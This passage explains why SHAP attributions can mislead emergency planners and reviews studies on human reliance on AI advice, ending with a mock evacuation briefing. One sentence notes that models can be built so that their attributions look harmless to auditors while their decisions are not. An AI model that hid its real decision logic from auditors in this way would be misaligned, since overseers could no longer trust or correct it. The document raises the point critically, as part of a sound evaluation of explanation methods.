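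A small share can mislead too. If 97 per cent of households own a car, car ownership will hardly affect most predictions and will have a short bar in a summary chart, even though the other 3 per cent may be unable to leave without a bus.

No version of SHAP can fix this, because the survey doesn't record what carless households would have done with a car. A county would learn more by offering transport in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing how many people left there and elsewhere.

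### Small changes to an input

Even a planner asking only about the model can read too much into a share, which doesn't show how the prediction would change if the input changed. Suppose a model's only input is the forecast surge, and at 10 feet it predicts that 60 per cent of households will leave. If its average prediction over the background is 40 per cent, the surge's share is +20 points. At 11 feet the prediction might rise to 65 per cent or dip to 55. The share at 10 feet is +20 either way, because SHAP compares the prediction with the background average, not with the prediction for a slightly higher surge. If the prediction at 10 feet equalled that average, the share would be zero, however much another foot of water would change the prediction.

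Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Someone sees only the shares for one case and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in an input, such as "rises" and "falls". For any rule they might use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant description. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule based on the shares alone is guaranteed to beat guessing.

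The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the prediction and which treat each input separately when the model does. It assumes a continuous input, with some background cases outside the range of the small changes. It also assumes that the model could take almost any shape away from the case being explained. This is true of neural networks but not of linear models, whose shares do reveal the direction. The proof doesn't formally cover tree ensembles, because their predictions move in steps, but the surge example applies to them too.

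A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. They used the shares to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

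Their remedy is to run the model. To find out whether small changes to one input matter, an analyst tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one. The chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and L is the most the output can change per unit of input. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, which is still practical for a fast model. A tree ensemble has no such L because its predictions jump, but its thresholds are all on record, so the analyst can try one value between each neighbouring pair.

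The shares still divide the difference between this zone and the background, and a dependence plot of many zones can show a dip at 11 feet that one zone's shares would not show. But a share near zero does not prove that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers studying cancer trials who inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules made no difference to the trials' survival results. The inference may have been right, but it did not follow from those values.

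### Credit for an irrelevant warning

SHAP can also give credit to an input that could not have changed the prediction. For example, a rule might flag coastal zones with a surge warning and inland zones with a river warning. It doesn't flag a coastal zone that has a river warning but no surge warning. If all eight combinations of the three inputs are equally likely, the rule flags half of all zones, so the SHAP values for this zone must add up to the drop from 0.5 to 0. They are −3/8 for the missing surge warning, −1/4 for the coastal location and +1/8 for the river warning, even though the rule doesn't use river warnings in coastal zones.

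Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a rule of exactly this form. They object that the river warning is irrelevant, since a coastal location and no surge warning are enough to determine the output. They also find the opposite fault for a coastal zone with both warnings, where the location gets a share of zero although "coastal, with a surge warning" is a complete reason for the flag. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can get more credit than relevant ones in yes-or-no rules with any number of inputs.

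These results assume that every input is a yes-or-no fact and, in the worked example, that all combinations are equally common. The river warning's score of +1/8 is reasonable if the question is how this zone differs from all the others, because half the zones in the background are inland, where a river warning would have raised a flag. If the background contains only coastal zones, the river warning gets zero.

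The critics have since moved some way towards this view. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that Shapley's way of dividing credit is sound and that the trouble comes from v(S), the value given to each group of known inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to the choice of v(S). One alternative sets v(S) to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. The location and the missing surge warning then get half the credit each, and the river warning gets none. But these shares no longer add up to a difference in predicted departures or rescue need, which is a disadvantage for a planner.

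Ordinary SHAP gives the river warning a bar on the chart, but removing the warning and rerunning the rule would show that it didn't affect the decision. A duty officer therefore shouldn't rely on the bar to tell residents that it did.

### Rival methods and retrained models

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of one prediction, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with their own method on a random forest that predicts diabetes. For a 30-year-old with a predicted risk of 23.5 per cent, both methods ranked glucose first, but age raised the risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to their method. Their method measures how much, on average, knowing a value should change someone's estimate of the model's output. SHAP measures how the output changes when the input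 moves from the background to that value. Both answers can be correct, as they were for elevation, but a chart labelled only "importance" doesn't show which quantity was measured.

SHAP explanations can also change when an analyst retrains the model. Training a tree ensemble usually involves some random choices. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, these choices may determine which one the first trees use, and later trees build on that. The predictions hardly change, but the importance SHAP assigns can shift from one input to the other.

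Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings of this kind in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They trained 50 XGBoost models on breast-cancer data and compared the importance rankings of two measures of cell nucleus size that had a correlation of 0.98. The order of the two reversed 48 per cent of the time. Two other inputs had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order reversed only 2 per cent of the time. Correlation therefore makes rankings unstable mainly when the inputs are also about equally important.

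Some of this instability arose because each retraining also used a new split of the data. With new splits, 37 per cent of all pairs of inputs reversed order more than a tenth of the time. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the figure fell to 23 per cent. With neural networks and new splits, it was 87 per cent.

If Δ is the average gap between two inputs' importance and σ is its standard deviation across retrained models, the chance that any one model reverses their order is roughly

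Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and calculating

Z = Δ / (σ/√M)

where M is the number of models. They treat a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96, and otherwise recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models.

That check is too lenient for a county that will use only one model. Suppose the gap averages 2 points over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 4. Z is 2.5, so the pair passes, but the chance that a single model reverses the order is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. A large Z shows only that the average ranking is reliable. Counting how many of the retrained models reverse the order is simpler and safer.

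Averaging may also require more models than the recommendation suggests. For the two measures of nuclei, averages of 25 models still reversed 30 per cent of the time. Averaging 50 models produced no reversals, but the test included only 50 models, so there was only one such average.

A county that averages SHAP explanations across several models should average the models' predictions too. Otherwise its explanations will not describe the single model whose predictions it uses. This is easy with Shapley values, because the Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' values, as long as all of them use the same background data and output units.

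### Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that neither such an explanation nor the model behind it deserves much trust.

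This argument also applies to SHAP. Its shares add up exactly to the prediction, but many wrong explanations add up too. In the example with the order and the coast, the rise from 10 to 70 per cent could be split between the two as 35 + 25, 50 + 10 or 0 + 60.

The shares also fail to reproduce the model's other predictions. Starting from 10 and adding 35 for the order gives 45 per cent for an inland zone under an order, where the model predicts 30. Adding 25 for the location gives 35 per cent for a coastal zone without an order, where the model predicts 20. The explanation matches the model in two of the four situations and is 15 points too high in the other two. This mismatch is unavoidable because the order and the location have a joint effect, which a simple sum cannot represent. SHAP interaction values would show that effect here, but a model with forty inputs has 780 pairs to read, as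 well as any effects that involve three or more inputs.

Rudin's point is correct, but a summary that leaves something out can still be useful, as averages and maps are. Rudin suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions", which is a fair description of a SHAP chart. Whether a summary is good enough depends on how it will be used. An analyst who follows a false lead to a river gauge loses an hour, but a family given a false reason for losing its place on a rescue list is wronged by the explanation as well as by the loss.

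Rudin's example of a misleading explanation comes from criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, to find out how they were calculated. It found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that a linear approximation can give credit to race just because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS does use. ProPublica used a regression rather than SHAP, but the mistake is the same one that gives elevation credit in a model that never uses it. Nobody outside the company can be certain whether COMPAS depends on race, because the formula is secret.

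Kumar and colleagues also note that people can deliberately build a model whose attributions look harmless to an auditor when its decisions are not.

### Finding faults and screening neighbourhoods

Attributions are best supported as a way to find possible faults in a model, which a person then checks. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (one of the inventors of SHAP) examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on images from the sources used in training and much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps made with a method related to SHAP highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the text markers that radiographers add. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the networks could score well by recognising the source.

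Testing at other hospitals had already revealed a problem, and the maps helped identify it. An emergency planner might use attributions the same way on a network that finds floodwater in aerial photographs. If the attributions are concentrated on a date stamp, the training photographs need checking.

Han (2026) accepts Rudin's warning about high-stakes decisions on individuals but argues that SHAP is faithful enough for aggregate screening of large numbers of places. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* uses a tree ensemble to predict which of 83,359 US census tracts have low rates of broadband subscription, and SHAP to suggest whether officials should first investigate a tract's income and education or its remoteness and the age of its residents.

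The study gives this defence some support. Han trained five models, each on data that left out a different region of the country, and all five had the same ten leading inputs. The screening also worked slightly better than ranking tracts by income. The tenth of tracts that the model ranked highest contained 38.0 per cent of the national shortfall in subscriptions, compared with 35.2 per cent for the tenth with the lowest incomes. But that improvement came from the model's predictions and would have been the same without SHAP.

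Another of Han's tests shows that an official could be wrong to read the ranking as a list of the inputs the model needs. The top input was income multiplied by education. Han removed it and 13 other engineered combinations, then retrained the model, and R² barely changed, from 0.533 to 0.534. Most of the credit moved to income, whose average share rose from 0.018 to 0.030.

Income and education remained the leading *group* throughout, and Han draws conclusions at the group level. Han also says that the shares are not causes and that any programme based on them needs a pilot first.

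Random errors in the shares tend to cancel out when averaged over thousands of tracts, but errors caused by correlated inputs may not, because they can point the same way in every tract. The main advantage of screening is that officials investigate before they act. A county could reasonably use SHAP to choose which neighbourhoods to visit before hurricane season, or which data to check first. Using SHAP as the only stated reason for sending a boat to one street and not another would be much harder to defend.

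### A test procedure for a county

An analyst can run the following tests before hurricane season. The cut-offs are matters of judgement, and the county should set its own before it sees the results.

1. Try data with a known answer. Keep the county's real inputs, so that their correlations stay the same, but generate the outcomes from a short formula, such as the invented one for evacuation. Run marginal SHAP on the formula itself first, and compare the results with shares worked out by hand from its weights. Then train the opaque model on the generated outcomes and explain that. If the software gets the formula wrong, stop using it. If only the trained model gives a large share to an input that is not in the formula, change that input and rerun the model, which may really have learned to use it.

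2. Change the background data. Draw several random samples from the same population, and check that the leading inputs stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues did this for one neural network, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable with 50 background cases and 4 per cent with 200, so a larger sample may be enough. If the leading input still changes, stop. Next, switch the comparison from the whole county to zones under the same order. The shares *should* change this time, and every chart has to state which comparison it uses.

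3. Retrain the model 25 times with different random seeds, and once more with each past storm left out. Explain the same 20 or so zones each time. If the main reason given for a zone changes in more than one model in ten, stop giving reasons for individual zones.

4. Group the correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues group those with a correlation above 0.5, which might put distance, elevation and flood zone together. Repeat the retraining test with each group treated as a single input. If the groups are stable and the separate inputs are not, publish only the groups. If the groups are unstable too, don't publish a ranking.

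5. Remove the top input, retrain, and score the new model on storms left out of training. Then do the same for its whole group. If accuracy survives the loss of one input, another probably carries the same information. If it survives the loss of the whole group, stop telling people that these inputs are what the forecast depends on, even if SHAP describes the original model correctly.

Huang and Marques-Silva's results show why the known-answer test comes first. They ran the standard SHAP software on small yes-or-no models whose exact Shapley values they could also compute. The software ranked all the inputs correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases. Some of the misordered inputs may have had almost equal Shapley values, but a county would want to know whether they did before printing a ranking.

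A model can pass all five tests and still produce a misleading explanation for an unusual zone during a storm. Before an officer acts on a particular reason, the analyst should check it by rerunning the model, as in the test of FLARE's written reasons. If the chart attributes most of the prediction to the evacuation order, but removing the order barely changes the prediction, the officer should disregard the chart.

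## Presenting a prediction to people who must decide quickly

A correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. A duty officer with five minutes to decide needs to accept a model's prediction when it is right and change it when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly found that showing people a model's workings, or reasons for its predictions, doesn't make them better at this. Many of the participants were online workers paid a few dollars for small tasks, who may behave quite differently from a trained officer, but the studies of professionals are hardly more encouraging.

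### Pricing flats with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions, a linear regression with two or eight inputs.

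People who saw the two-input formula understood the model in the sense that they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying their model's predictions.

The test ended with some unusual flats, including a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised its estimate by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

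The likely reason is that people busy reading the formula overlooked the bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

This is good evidence for showing a duty officer a familiarity warning, but the test favoured the warning because the researchers chose the odd flats themselves, so there were no false alarms. Software that compares a storm with the training data will sometimes warn about storms the model handles well, and officers who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

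### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

People also tend to read an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted were right 88 per cent of the time.

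That small difference hides two effects that cancel out. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes for themselves.)

Whether the effects cancel depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that an explanation adds one percentage point to people's accuracy when the AI is right and takes away five when it is wrong. If the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, the net effect is

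(0.84 × 1) − (0.16 × 5) = +0.04 points

If an unusual storm cuts the AI's accuracy to 60 per cent, the explanation's net effect is 0.6 − 2.0, or −1.4 points. An explanation that seemed harmless in ordinary seasons would then do harm when the officer most needed to catch mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve; a person can suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

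Medical training does not fully protect people from being misled by a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose the cause. Their accuracy without help was 73.0 per cent. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps that should have helped clinicians notice the bias did not clearly reduce the harm. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

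### Whether the officer should answer first

The first number people see tends to pull their own estimate towards it, and hurried people stop adjusting away from it sooner. One remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar delays on 199 online workers, who chose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. The delays reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a county should not choose a design just by asking officers which one they like.

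*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied how people use AI recommendations when time is short. Online workers used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one, worth half a point, 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. The first experiment had 159 participants and included tasks with on-screen timers.

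| Advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or inferior advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Before the person answers | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| After a first answer | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with timers throughout or with none. The timers significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice before answering. Under time pressure, this group was faster and followed more bad advice than people who answered before seeing the advice, but the two groups had similar overall scores.

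In the first experiment, answering before seeing the model's advice took about 17 seconds longer per puzzle. An officer deciding when to evacuate a zone has that time, but a 911 dispatcher may not. Swaroop and colleagues also note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice, which is a drawback if the model is better than they are.

People differed a good deal in how much they relied on the AI, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes of the second experiment predicted whether they would rely on it too much in the next ten. A county might therefore use a timed rehearsal to find out which officers need more practice in questioning the model.

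### Dispatchers, forecasters and fraud analysts

Stig Blomberg and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre. Software analysed incoming calls and alerted the dispatcher in about half of the cases where it suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alerts (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 without them (90.5 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance.

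Across all calls, the software identified 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts identified 77.5 per cent, so the alerts could have helped dispatchers find more. But fewer than one in five alerts was for a real arrest, which gave dispatchers good reason to doubt them. The trial tested alerts rather than explanations, but it shows that an accurate model may make little difference in a working control room.

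*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP in fraud detection with 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, across 3,735 case reviews. The analysts saw a model's score for each case, either alone or with a SHAP chart and short written reasons. The study compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they treat absent inputs.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of an analyst reporting greater confidence by about half. Conditional SHAP raised these odds most, by 58 per cent, while the 11 per cent rise for marginal SHAP could be due to chance. More confidence without more accuracy could do harm in an emergency, because a confident officer is probably less likely to phone somebody who knows the area.

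These results do not rule out a small benefit. With marginal SHAP, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those with no explanation, but the margin of error ranges from considerable harm to a slight improvement. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that presumably wanted explanations to help.

Mariana Cains and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about new AI guidance for hail and storm type. The forecasters said they decide gradually whether to trust such guidance. This suggests that a storm is a bad time to introduce a model, although interviews can't show whether the guidance improved their forecasts.

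### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

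The benefit of combining people with an AI depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 and the two together with 69. In identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 and the two together 90. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to combined performance overall.

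The same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. The pattern is similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

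That is the most encouraging result for explanations in this work, but it is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. A chatbot's explanation also has little in common with a SHAP chart. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of the work. For instance, an evacuation model could calculate departures from the housing data while the officer adds information missing from the data, such as a closed bridge. It is less clear whether officers should then change the model's total, because nobody knows whether officers or models predict departures better. The post-storm comparison that the county's contract requires would help answer this.

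### Reasons that an officer can check

Explanations help more when checking them is easier than solving the problem. In five studies with 731 participants, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the AI drew its route, because checking a drawn route is much quicker than finding one. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, drawing the route made little difference.

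No explanation can prove that 2,650 households will leave, but an officer can check parts of the calculation. The officer can confirm "The estimate assumes that the order covers the whole zone" with one phone call, whereas "distance to coast: +12" gives the officer nothing to check. Even a successful check can mislead. Swaroop and colleagues included inferior medicines in their puzzles because people could easily confirm that one of these would work and then stop looking for a better one. Similarly, confirming that a model's inputs are correct does not show that its prediction is correct.

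### Explanations written by language models

Officers may find sentences easier to read than a bar chart, and language models can write them quickly. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried this for road crashes in New York City in *RaX-Crash*. They used XGBoost to predict whether a crash would cause no injury, an injury or a death. They then gave two small language models, LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, a description of the crash and XGBoost's predicted probabilities, and used them to write a short explanation.

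To score the text, Zhu and colleagues compared the risk factors it mentioned with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values. Recall is the share of those three inputs that the text mentions. Precision is the share of the factors in the text that are among the three. The score is their harmonic mean:

2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose the top three inputs are the hour, the share of people thrown from a vehicle and the number of people involved. A text that mentions the hour, people thrown from a vehicle, rain and speeding has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/4, so it scores 0.57. LLaMA averaged 0.67 for recall and 0.57 for precision, for a score of 0.61. DeepSeek averaged 0.62 and 0.50, for a score of 0.55. Their texts left out about a third of the leading inputs, and 40% to 50% of the factors they mentioned were not among the top three.

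Even a perfect score would not show that the text described the factors behind XGBoost's prediction. The language models did not receive the SHAP values, so they may have listed things that generally make crashes dangerous. A fixed sentence about darkness, pedestrians and seat belts might score nearly as well and would have been a useful comparison. The score also ignores direction, so a text stating that seat belts increased the danger would get full credit for mentioning them.

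A fluent explanation can also distract people from a weak prediction. XGBoost identified only 7.7 per cent of fatal crashes, which is consistent with two out of 26. Zhu and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, and they recommend doing so before any agency adopts the system.

For an evacuation model, a fixed template is safer, with software inserting the inputs and numbers into sentences that an analyst wrote before the season. If a county wants a language model to improve the wording, it should give that model the actual SHAP values and have software check that every input, number and direction in the text matches them. The analyst still needs to rerun the evacuation model to test the main reason, as with FLARE's written reasoning.

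### Emergency alerts written by AI

Some emergency managers already use chatbots to communicate with the public. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made by a chatbot, showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, described the graphic to Bittle (2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). Most emergency agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe that many already do. Chatbots appeal to emergency managers because managers often write alerts in jargon that the public can't follow.

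The public may trust AI-written emergency messages too readily. A University of Texas team found that people often considered them more credible than human-written ones (Texas Connect, 2025). Junfeng Jiao, one of the researchers, thinks a person's generation is among the strongest influences on trust in AI. Greater credibility helps when an alert is right but makes a wrong alert more dangerous.

Software's access to current information matters more than the quality of its writing. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a preparedness assistant built on Anthropic's Claude with 69 cases in which a real National Weather Service alert was active. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave false reassurance in 26 cases (38 per cent). It never denied that there was an alert, but these answers implied that conditions were calm. Instructing it to disclose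 that it couldn't see alerts did not help, as it then gave false reassurance in 31 cases. With access to the alerts, it gave no false reassurance.

The assistant still made errors when it had access to alerts. With a neutral prompt, it raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of the comparison cases with no active alert, but it raised none with the prompt written for public use. It also treated the Weather Service's test messages as real alerts. A single rater judged all the alert-case responses, and another might have judged some of them differently, but the gap between 26 cases and none is too large for that to matter much.

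A county that uses AI to draft alerts should therefore copy the place, time, hazard and instructions directly from the official decision, and let the software change only the wording around them. A second person should compare those four items with the decision before anyone sends the alert. This recommendation is a judgement based on two kinds of failure, and researchers have not tested the procedure.

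### A procedure before and during a storm

The experiments support some parts of a briefing better than others.

| Step | Evidence | What is still judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Study the model before the season | Online workers could predict a simple formula's output (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | That early study improves decisions in a storm |
| Rehearse its failures against a clock | Individual habits of overreliance persisted among online workers (Swaroop and colleagues) | That rehearsal changes those habits |
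| Write down an estimate before seeing the model's | Less overreliance among online workers, at some cost in time | That officers benefit too |
| Show the prediction and its uncertainty | Online workers did well with an answer and its confidence (Bansal and colleagues), but pooled results show no clear effect of confidence | The best way to show a range |
| Put a familiarity warning first | Online workers corrected more errors when every warning was right | How many false alarms officers will tolerate |
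| Give at most three reasons, all checkable | Checkable explanations helped in hard mazes, but SHAP did not improve fraud decisions | The limit of three, and any benefit in emergencies |
| Record every change and compare it with the outcome | None | The whole step |

Before storm season, officers should predict the model's output for a few zones by hand and compare their answers with what the model actually produces. If the model is opaque, they can study how its predictions for past storms change when an analyst changes one input. They should see the full formula or SHAP charts at this stage, when there is time to ask questions, and not during a storm.

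Rehearsals should include storms that the model predicted badly and planted faults, such as an evacuation order that never reached the input data. They should also include cases where the model is right, or officers will learn to reject every prediction. The analyst should record how often officers follow wrong predictions and how often they reject right ones, because a legal duty of human oversight achieves little if the person in charge can't tell the two apart.

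A county could also use rehearsals to test whether reasons help its own staff, by showing the reasons in a random half of the cases. Suppose ten officers each decide 20 cases and get about 70 per cent right. Each half contains 100 decisions, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 6.5 percentage points, even if the decisions are independent. One county would detect only a very large effect, so neighbouring counties should run the same cases and combine their results.

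### A mock briefing

It is 8 a.m. on Friday, 72 hours before a hurricane's expected landfall. The duty officer has to plan for a coastal zone of 4,000 households, 1,000 of them in mobile homes. Before opening the briefing, the officer writes down an estimate of 3,000 departures under an evacuation order. The briefing, which uses the invented evacuation formula from earlier sections, then shows the following.

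| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | Another hurricane flooded a nearby city 25 days ago. No storm in the training data followed another so closely. |
| Prediction | 2,650 households leave under an order, and 1,260 without one. |
| Range under an order | 1,950 to 3,350, based on errors in six past storms. |
| Reasons to check | The order covers the whole zone. The zone has 1,000 mobile homes, according to the county's June list. |
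| Not in the model | Car ownership, recent disasters and traffic from other zones. |

The analyst wrote the warning by hand because recent disasters are not among the model's inputs. The range comes from the largest of the six past errors, 700 households. If the new storm resembles the others, each of the seven storms is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance of an error above 700 is one in seven. The warning is a reason to think the chance is higher this time.

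The officer makes two phone calls to confirm the boundaries of the order and the number of mobile homes. Many residents saw last month's flooding on television, so the officer raises the estimate to 3,200 and records the reason in one line.

Households take an average of 1.3 cars, and the road carries 250 cars an hour. Clearing the road would therefore take about 14 hours if 2,650 households leave, as the model predicts, or about 17 if 3,200 leave, as the officer estimates. Even if all 4,000 left, it would take only 21 hours. Dangerous winds will arrive in 60 hours, so on these figures the county could wait until Saturday night to give the order, whichever estimate is right.

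But the last line of the page lists traffic from other zones, which could fill the road as it did before Hurricane Rita. If inland traffic uses half the road, clearing all 4,000 households will take almost 42 hours, and the order has to go out within 18 hours. The officer recommends issuing the evacuation order for the coastal zone on Friday evening and asks for a simultaneous announcement telling inland residents to stay off the road.
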